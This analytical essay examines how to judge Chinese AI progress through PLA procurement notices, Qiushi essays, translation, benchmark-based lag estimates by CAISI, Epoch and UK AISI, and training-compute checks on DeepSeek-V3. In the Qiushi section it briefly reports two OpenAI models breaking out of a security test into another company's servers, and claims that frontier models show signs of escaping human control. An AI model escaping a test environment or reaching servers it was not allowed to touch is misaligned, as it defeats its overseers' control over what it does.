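| Request for proposals | A need that some office can describe | Whether anyone can meet it |
| Contract award | Who won, and often the price | Whether the product works |
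| Job advertisement | Skills and equipment a company expects to need | Whether it hires anyone |
| Listed company's filing | Past spending, income and debts | The quality of the technology |
| Technical or professional essay | Problems that specialists are discussing | Whether their superiors agree |

A naval office that asks for software to identify submarines has stated an intention, and one that signs a contract has made a purchase, but neither has a working system until crews can use the software at sea. Documents seldom show that directly. Repeat orders, maintenance contracts and training courses are better signs, because an office has less reason to pay for them if the software has failed.

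Ding argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that debates about Chinese AI pay too much attention to inventing the technology and too little to spreading it. He thinks China is much worse at spreading AI than at inventing it. A government call for AI in every industry is therefore weak evidence of how many factories use it.

Job advertisements can reveal things a company would not announce. If a developer wants engineers to move its training code from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, it probably has Huawei chips or expects to get some. But companies advertise jobs they never fill, and one advertisement cannot show how many chips the developer has.

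Filings are more reliable about money, since executives can face penalties for false ones. Z.ai's prospectus for its Hong Kong listing showed that it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, roughly seven times its revenue. DeepSeek, which had no outside shareholders to inform, published nothing comparable for that year.

Professional essays are most useful when the writers admit weaknesses. RAND (2026) used more than 100 articles from 16 journals linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to study the direction and difficulties of its AI programme. CSET had earlier reviewed dozens of Chinese articles on AI and warfare and found defence experts worried that technical problems could keep the PLA from benefiting from AI.

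Civilian writers make similar admissions. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in the Party magazine 红旗文稿 (*Red Flag Manuscripts*), Yang Jianlei wrote that China still depended on others for high-end training chips and that Chinese researchers were better at improving existing approaches than at finding new ones. Like the Soviet admissions of failure in computing, these statements are more credible than boasts, though anyone arguing for more state support also has a reason to point to weaknesses.

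### What the Chinese army asked for

The most detailed public evidence on the PLA's AI purchases comes from its own requests for proposals, which invite companies to bid. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They selected these from a larger set of procurement documents using keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which classified documents by whether they concerned AI.

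Their broad definition covered anything that might involve building or using AI, hardware that might support it, and the collection or labelling of data, but left out medical systems. The documents included early declarations of intent as well as open tenders, so the same project could appear more than once and the number of projects may be well below 9,000.

The same language model translated the documents and extracted the main details. The researchers checked a sample of its work, then read a large share of the documents themselves and consulted the Chinese originals. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests about robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later studies. They report no error rate for the selection or the translation.

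The requests were often surprisingly specific:

- One office wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.
- Another wanted a system for making deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio), with a library of source material in at least ten languages. A separate request was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet.
- A security system was to have more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses.
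- Several offices wanted software to identify submarines from sonar recordings or to work out a satellite's orbit.
- One wanted a language model that would watch the internet for early signs of an epidemic like Covid.

Many of the budgets were small, and contractors often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues concluded that the PLA was experimenting widely and expected some projects to fail. They thought it published such sensitive requests partly to reach commercial companies that had not worked for it before. However, many notices required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excluded the newest companies.

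They also concluded that the PLA was emphasising ways to counter American strengths, especially submarines and satellites. The evidence for this is weaker. They based it on their impression from reading the requests, and did not count them by purpose because many were too vague or served several purposes. Any large navy would want better sonar software. They assumed that ambiguous maritime requests were for military use because the buyer was the PLA, which is reasonable, but those requests cannot then be used as evidence for that assumption.

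The paper acknowledges that it covers only unclassified requests and cannot show whether any of them produced a system that the PLA adopted. It found no requests for major weapons, but that is almost no evidence about whether China is building AI into them, because the PLA would hardly advertise such requests to unfamiliar companies.

News coverage can lose these distinctions. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* listed "autonomous decision-making systems" among the things Beijing was already experimenting with. Probasco and colleagues had mostly described decision support, software that gives a human commander information and suggestions.

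Contract awards show what the PLA bought, not just what it intended to buy. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. They name 1,560 winners, of which 1,222, or 78 per cent, won only one contract. State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still won the most contracts. The PLA may not publish every award, and some awards came after the period ended, so the ratio of 2,857 awards to 9,000 requests, about a third, is not a reliable estimate of the share of requests that led to a contract.

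Winning a contract doesn't prove competence either. *The Diplomat* magazine's *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026) reports that the PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT company with 266 employees, from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified documents. Such violations are apparently common.

Analysts already use this evidence in American policy debates. Probasco and colleagues found requests for Nvidia and AMD chips and for DeepSeek's models. In April 2026, during a debate over limits on chip sales, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* used procurement documents to argue that American chips would help the PLA develop and use military AI. The requests are good evidence that the PLA wants these chips, but they do not show how many it received or how much worse it would do with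 Chinese ones.

### A sentence in *Qiushi*

Analysts also have to judge how much authority political writing carries. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee, published an essay on governing AI internationally, 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. The byline, Qing Yuan, is probably a pen name, which Party publications often use for work by their own staff. The author wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

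Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his view along with a more cautious one, that the journal was giving its own opinion and not announcing a policy change.

The essay's timing is one argument for its importance. It appeared three days before Xi Jinping met President Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to work on "joint guardrails" for AI. Chinese views had also been changing for years. By August 2024, the Carnegie Endowment had found that AI safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities, though it was still linked to competition with the United States.

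In July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website (钟言, 2026), discussed two OpenAI models that had broken out of a security test and into another company's servers. It called loss of control a real risk but attributed the warning about human survival to Elon Musk. The November article in the print journal went further by giving that warning in its author's own voice.

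The two articles also share a nearly identical sentence calling for laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Officials tend to repeat approved wording, and this sentence probably came from Xi's July speech on AI, which both articles cite. The line about survival appears in only one article, so it does not look like approved wording.

A more sceptical reader would note that it is one sentence in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. The author used all these dangers to argue that no country can manage AI alone, then criticised American export controls. The remedies start with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief and leave room for industry to experiment, but they do not include slowing AI down.

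Senior officials had also sounded different two months earlier. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, signed an essay listing six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political system (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). According to Thorbecke (2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*), Chen put social stability first and did not mention human extinction. *Qiushi* has more authority on Party theory, but a minister's signed essay is better evidence of what his ministry will work on.

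Translators also disagree over the phrase 智能爆发. English readers have taken it as "intelligence explosion", which usually means AI rapidly improving itself, while some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a burst of intelligence, so the author may not have had self-improving AI in mind. Either way, the rest of the sentence is about AI acquiring goals of its own and endangering people.

On 27 November 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) reprinted the passage on *Qiushi*'s website, so the editors had not backed away from it after the summit. But the reprint is not independent support, because *Qiushi* was repeating its own article. Most likely, the Party now considers the danger acceptable to discuss in its main theory journal but has not committed to any new action on it. The same warning in a speech by Xi or in binding rules for AI developers would be stronger evidence.

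Readers also have to separate a publication's authority from that of the people it quotes. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The interview shows that a prominent scientist could make this argument in an official newspaper, but not that the government agreed with him.

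### Translation with language models

Cold War readers relied on large government translation offices. Today universities, think tanks and individuals do much of the public translation work. CSET and Stanford's DigiChina project translate policy documents, and the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute translates military texts. Newsletters such as *Sinification* present essays by Chinese scholars. One of these essays, Di's *China's AI Strategy*, compares China's release of open models to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside.

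Editors choose to translate what will interest foreigners, so a professor's striking essay can become better known abroad than a dull regulation that companies have to obey. A translation can also repeat news from the reader's own country. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a *Global Times* report that AI might destroy humanity, but the report retold an article about Anthropic researchers from the American outlet Axios. An analyst who counted it as a Chinese warning would be counting the American one twice.

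Language models have made translation so cheap that analysts no longer have to choose a few documents to translate before knowing what the rest contain. If each of the 9,000 procurement documents comes to 3,000 words in English, translating them all at the Joint Publications Research Service's mid-1960s rate of $16 per 1,000 words would have cost $432,000 in the dollars of that time. At OpenAI's 2025 list prices for GPT-4.1-mini, it would have cost less than $100.

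But errors have become harder to see. Raw machine translation in the 1960s was so clumsy that readers knew to distrust it, while modern models produce fluent English even when they mistranslate a term. The Chinese term 目标检测 can mean finding a military target, but in computer vision it usually means detecting any kind of object. Probasco and colleagues warned that some requests they listed under space targeting might concern only surveillance. They also could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital calculations.

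A more accurate translation would not settle either question, because the Chinese is ambiguous too. Settling them takes someone who knows both the technology and how the PLA buys equipment, and such people are still scarce. ALPAC heard of a similar problem in the 1960s, when it was told that agencies were short of analysts rather than translators.

### Sources that close

Cheap translation helps only if foreigners can get the documents. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended foreign access to dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data. Chinese services that sell company records also restricted foreign users. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Beijing had acted partly because American think tanks, including CSET, had used public data to write about sensitive subjects.

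If that is right, publishing findings from open sources can help to close them. The procurement notices that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. The team did not cite individual notices because the material was sensitive, but invited readers with questions to get in touch. Their caution is understandable, but it prevents other researchers from independently checking how the team chose or interpreted the requests it quotes.

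The United States also closed sources, though for different reasons. During the Cold War, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated foreign broadcasts and newspapers, and libraries could get many of the translations. The public could later subscribe to them through World News Connection, a Commerce Department service that ended in December 2013. The CIA still had an open-source office, but university researchers lost a regular supply of professional translations just as Chinese technology was becoming more important.

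### China's collectors and a proposed American centre

China organises this work very differently. According to CSET, China's system for following foreign science rests on rules dating from 1958 and supported its development of nuclear weapons. Separate organisations do the work at every level of government, and Chinese leaders look to open sources first, while American agencies mostly use them to support secret reporting.

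CSET has published two figures for the size of this workforce. Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues write in *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center* that China has more than 60,000 open-source collectors and analysts, but they cite no source. CSET's longer study gives a figure of about 100,000, which includes "field operatives". Neither publication gives a separate number for operatives, so the difference of about 40,000 is not a reliable count of them.

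Any count of the people who do this work is uncertain, because the Chinese word for it, *qingbao*, covers both "intelligence" and "information". A count of *qingbao* workers could include a librarian who finds foreign patents for a local factory as well as an analyst who briefs a minister. The figures are believable as a sign of a very large system, but they are a poor basis for comparison with the staff of American intelligence agencies, who do a narrower job.

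Chhabra and colleagues proposed that the United States respond by creating a National Science and Technology Analysis Center. It would be independent, like the National Science Foundation, and would read foreign research for the whole government and partly for companies and universities. They argued that the United States could no longer assume it led in most fields, because its share of the world's research spending had fallen from more than two-thirds in 1960 to less than a third. They also argued that the laws governing intelligence agencies make it hard for them to share findings with outsiders or to compare foreign abilities with American ones.

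The second argument is better. A smaller share of world research means there is more to read abroad, but it does not show that existing agencies read it badly. Most questions about foreign AI require a comparison with American work, and an agency that cannot easily make one will struggle to answer them.

There are reasonable objections to the centre. It might duplicate work that the armed forces, the Energy Department's laboratories and CSET already do. It would compete with AI companies for the same few specialists. If it published its findings, Chinese officials could see which sources to close next, and if it kept them secret, it would lose much of its advantage over the CIA. CSET also has a stake in whether the centre is created, because it does this kind of work itself.

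The case is strongest for a modest centre that would copy documents before they disappear, translate them and let qualified researchers check one another's readings. There is much less evidence for a centre that would also try to forecast technology and guide research spending, because such forecasts have done poorly.

Chhabra later joined President Biden's National Security Council staff, but the government took smaller steps. In March 2024 the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA published a strategy for open-source intelligence covering 2024 to 2026. In 2025 the House Intelligence Committee set up a subcommittee on the subject, and the Trump administration told agencies in its AI Action Plan to prioritize intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. These measures left most of the work with the intelligence agencies, which Chhabra and colleagues thought had neglected it. None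 created a public archive, so a researcher who wants to check the PLA's notices from 2023 and 2024 still has to ask CSET.

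## Testing the models that Chinese companies release

The Chinese army's procurement notices have disappeared from the internet, but a company cannot take back an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model, set it new problems and compare the results with the company's claims, instead of having to trust the measurements in a paper. Captured equipment gave American engineers the same advantage during the Korean War, but testers of an open-weight model have an exact copy of a current product.

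Private groups, as well as governments, can test these models. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The main American government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its series of reports on Chinese models began in 2025 with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That December, CAISI (2025) judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Those reports gave a separate percentage for each test. In 2026 CAISI began to combine the tests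 into one score and to express the difference as a capability lag, which is how much later one country's models reach a level of performance than another's.

### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own cloud servers, with the settings the developer recommends. It reaches the closed American models through cloud services. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five fields. CAISI (2026) reported these results, among others:

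| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
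| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

To combine such results, CAISI uses a method from exam research called item response theory. Given a table of which pupils answered which questions correctly, a statistician can estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats models as the pupils. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

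p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, which in May covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It gives equal weight to each of the five fields, and to each benchmark within a field.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their capabilities. CAISI scales its capability scores so that each 200-point increase triples the odds of success.

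DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, which is a success rate of about 93 per cent. (CAISI later described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold rise in odds. That makes the ratio about 14 to 1 but leaves the 93 per cent almost unchanged.)

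### From a score to eight months

CAISI used the score to estimate the lag by finding the American model that DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's successive best models, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead.

In those eight months the best American score had risen by about 460 points, or 57 a month. The margin of error on DeepSeek's score was 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate. The choice of tests affected the estimated gap far more. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

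The table shows how DeepSeek and CAISI could both have reported their results honestly. DeepSeek's report left out CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The average gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is 35 percentage points on these three benchmarks and 4 on the other six. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so DeepSeek's poor scores on the three were not the reason it picked them.

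A company can also improve its scores on well-known tests without making its model much better at anything else. Sometimes the training data contain the test questions or close copies, which researchers call contamination. Or the company can deliberately train the model on similar problems. CAISI guards against both by testing models on PortBench, which it wrote and keeps private, and on the unpublished part of ARC-AGI-2.

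But contamination probably does not fully explain DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek also did badly on CTF-Archive, even though it is public. The hacking and programming tests require a model to carry out many steps with software tools, and DeepSeek may have been weaker at that. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, also named demanding reasoning and tool use as weaknesses of Chinese models. He had no obvious reason to understate Chinese progress.

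### Kimi K3's own benchmarks and its cyber tests

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much a company's choice of tests can matter. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with the model in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Some commentators concluded that the American lead had shrunk to weeks.

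A week after the release, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 was well behind the best American models in its ability to carry out cyber attacks, but ahead of GLM-5.2.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | About 76% |
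| ExploitBench, full control of the program | – | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated attack on a company network | Step 11 of 32 | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |

(The 76 per cent comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.)

ExploitBench gives a model a faulty version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the fault. The model then has to turn the fault into the most powerful attack it can. K3 failed all 41 times to reach the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any commands. If its true success rate were 7 per cent, it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing every time, but even 7 per cent is far below the American models' rate of nearly half.

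The network test takes a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test shows only that K3 can attack small, badly protected systems once someone has given it a way in.

These results were preliminary. Moonshot had not yet released K3's parameters, and the testers could run only some of their usual tests. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone. Small differences on that benchmark mean little, since CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent two weeks earlier.

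A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, asked the Commerce Department to assess every major Chinese model within 72 hours (Huxiu published a Chinese translation of the report). CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 came out about three weeks after the model did. A three-day assessment would probably have to be at least as limited as the assessment of K3, and officials could easily mistake it for a full one.

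### Other measures of the lag

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as models four months older, but only as well on longer attacks as one almost seven months older. For most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

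The most recent comparison is in a joint November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to the report, an American AI developer tested Z.ai's newest open-weight model in September and found it comparable at building cyber exploits by itself to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Z.ai, but NIST also called the new model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. If the comparison is right, Z.ai improved very quickly, because in July its GLM-5.2 had scored only 21 per cent on ExploitBench, against 57 per cent for Mythos Preview.

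Epoch AI has the longest record. It combines scores from many benchmarks into an index on which GPT-5 has 150 points. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and measures how long ago the best American model last scored no higher.

| Estimate | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all fields | 8 months |
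| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| House Homeland Security Committee, November 2026 | Z.ai's newest model, cyber exploits only | 5 months |

Much of the difference between Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's eight comes from how they measure the lag. Epoch's 2026 estimate treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by more than statistical error. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months.

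The measured lag also depends on when the count starts. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. The best American score had hardly moved from GPT-5's release in August 2025 until mid-November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. The lag is eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, which K2.6 roughly matched, and five if counted from mid-November, when an American model clearly passed K2.6's level.

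### How the gap can be both 3 per cent and several months

Other organisations report the gap as a percentage, which usually makes it sound much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives Stanford's figure as 2.7 per cent. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

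These figures can be correct even if the lag is several months. The table below uses CAISI's formula to show how the same 460-point gap would look on tasks of different difficulty.

| Difficulty | DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds | GPT-5.5 succeeds | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 58% | 48 |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 |
| Easy | 90% | 99% | 9 |
| Very easy | 97% | 99.8% | 3 |

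As both countries' models improve, hard tasks become easy, so the percentage gap on a fixed test can fall from 43 to 3 without any change in the lag. Bloomberg Intelligence's falling percentages are therefore weak evidence that China is catching up. UK AISI provides better evidence because it measured a shorter lag directly, but only on cyber tasks.

A gap of three points can still matter a lot. A model that succeeds 97 per cent of the time fails about twelve times as often as one that succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time. If a job has 20 such steps that must all go right, and errors are independent, the weaker model finishes it 54 per cent of the time and the stronger one 95 per cent. This may be one reason Chinese models come close on short questions and fall behind on long tasks.

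A percentage difference between two index scores means even less, because it depends on where the scale starts. DeepSeek V4 Pro's CAISI score is 37 per cent below GPT-5.5's. If CAISI had added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would be 20 per cent, although the models would be the same. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored about 5 per cent, or nearly 8 points, below GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later. Epoch AI found that the best models gain about 14 points a year on the index, so the gap equals more than six months of progress.

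### Criticisms of CAISI's method

One objection is that a single score hides too much. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but had less than half its success rate at hacking, so its overall score depends heavily on how much weight each field gets. CAISI weights the fields equally, which is a reasonable convention but has no deeper justification. CAISI defends the simple formula by saying that it predicts results well, and it publishes the separate scores, so readers can weight the fields themselves.

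The comparison with GPT-5 is also less clear than it looks. CAISI's two sets of results share four benchmarks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro beat GPT-5's earlier scores on all of them:

| Benchmark | GPT-5, December 2025 report | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA | 87% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 97% |

If the two models were equal overall, either GPT-5 did better on the other tests or CAISI had changed its set-up between the reports. The eight-month lag therefore probably depends mostly on tests that appear in only one of the two reports.

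CAISI has also changed its tests. By July it had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had been 33 points behind, and added ExploitBench. The fall from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 may partly reflect the new tests. CAISI has good reason to replace tests, since they stop being useful once every model scores nearly 100 per cent, but changing them makes its reports harder to compare over time.

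Another objection is that outsiders may not get a model's best performance. In July CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, a bigger difference than the one between most of the leading models on those tests. CAISI checks its installation by reproducing some of the developer's results, but for DeepSeek V4 Pro it did this only on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, so it could have missed a fault that affected only long tasks with tools. CAISI gives every model the same basic software for such tasks, which is fair, but the software may suit some models better than others. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

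Critics can also point out that CAISI belongs to the department that enforces American limits on chip exports to China, and that outsiders can't inspect a private test such as PortBench. But publishing PortBench would let developers train on it, and DeepSeek is also behind on CAISI's public tests. UK AISI and SaferAI used their own tests and found Chinese models several months behind. Chinese researchers could settle part of the argument by running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on a new private test of their own.

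### Copied outputs

Testing shows what a model can do but not how its developer gave it those abilities. The developer may have used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the American models' outputs.

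A copied hacking skill is as dangerous as an original one, so whether a developer copied its model's skills matters less for judging present danger than for forecasting. A developer that depends on copying can stay a few months behind for years, but it may fall further behind if American companies block its accounts, and it cannot copy models it has no access to.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats K3's poor cyber results as support for the accusation against Moonshot. This is plausible because American companies try to stop their models from answering dangerous cyber questions, which would leave less to copy. But K3 would also have poor cyber results if Moonshot had simply trained it less on hacking. Z.ai's reported progress by September also suggests that Chinese developers can improve quickly in this field, whether or not they copy.

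A better test would be whether the lag grows after American companies block more accounts. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and mentions both a crackdown on distillation and export controls. If both take effect at once, a longer lag will not show which caused it.

### Unreleased models and future ones

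The gap between two models' release dates can differ from the gap between the dates when the companies finished them. In a hypothetical example, an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in June. A Chinese company finishes an equally good model in November and releases it in December. The releases are six months apart, but the American company finished its model ten months earlier.

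American companies hold some models back. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, and the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were also unreleased. Epoch AI notes that its index leaves out models without enough public test results, so it probably understates how far behind open-weight models are.

Chinese companies may also have better models than they release. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it does, outsiders would lose their best evidence, and the lag they measure could grow even while Chinese developers were catching up.

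The tests also do not predict what Chinese companies will release next. UK AISI said its results could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Rankings can also change within weeks. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because four American companies had released newer models.

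## Estimating chips, data centres and training compute

Tests of released models show how good a country's AI was a few months ago. To judge what its developers might build next, many analysts study the chips those developers can use. Chips leave physical traces that a new training method does not, because factories have to make them, customs officers may record them, and data centres have to power and cool them.

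Four quantities determine how much compute goes into a model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved × time

A training run usually achieves less than half the peak speed that chip makers publish, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An analyst who has counted a country's chips still has to estimate how many of them worked on one model, how efficiently and for how long. Even with the same compute, two developers can produce very different models. As with the Bitterfeld calcium, analysts can use a chip count to set an upper limit on what a country could produce, but not to predict when it will produce it.

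Analysts use three main methods. They estimate a single model's training compute from its developer's disclosures, count the chips a whole country has made, bought and smuggled, and measure individual data centres from satellite images, permits and power supplies.

### Checking DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail for outsiders to check one number against another. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to learn from the error. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only 37 billion of them, so the smaller number is the one that counts:

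6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, called pretraining. That is about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged 343 trillion operations a second. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China with slower connections between chips but about the same arithmetic speed. An H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and half as many on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek's chips therefore ran at about 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak or 17 per cent of their 8-bit peak. DeepSeek used both formats, so the fairest figure is between the two.

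Those shares are believable for a large training run. Even at the full 8-bit peak, the training would have taken about 460,000 chip-hours, so a claim of 300,000 could not have been true. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation is a common mistake, but it is easy to spot because the chips would have had to run at three times their maximum speed.

The check shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another, but all of them come from DeepSeek. People outside the company can confirm the number of parameters by downloading the model, but they can't confirm the number of tokens or hours. If the true values of both were twice as large, the figures would still be consistent.

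DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is also a poor guide to what the company spent. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, including the later stages of training, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Besides earlier research, the figure leaves out salaries and the cost of serving customers. It is also much lower than the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048, which would have cost about $51 million at $25,000 each. A rival could use the $5.6 million figure to estimate the cost of repeating the final run, but would need far more to build a company like DeepSeek.

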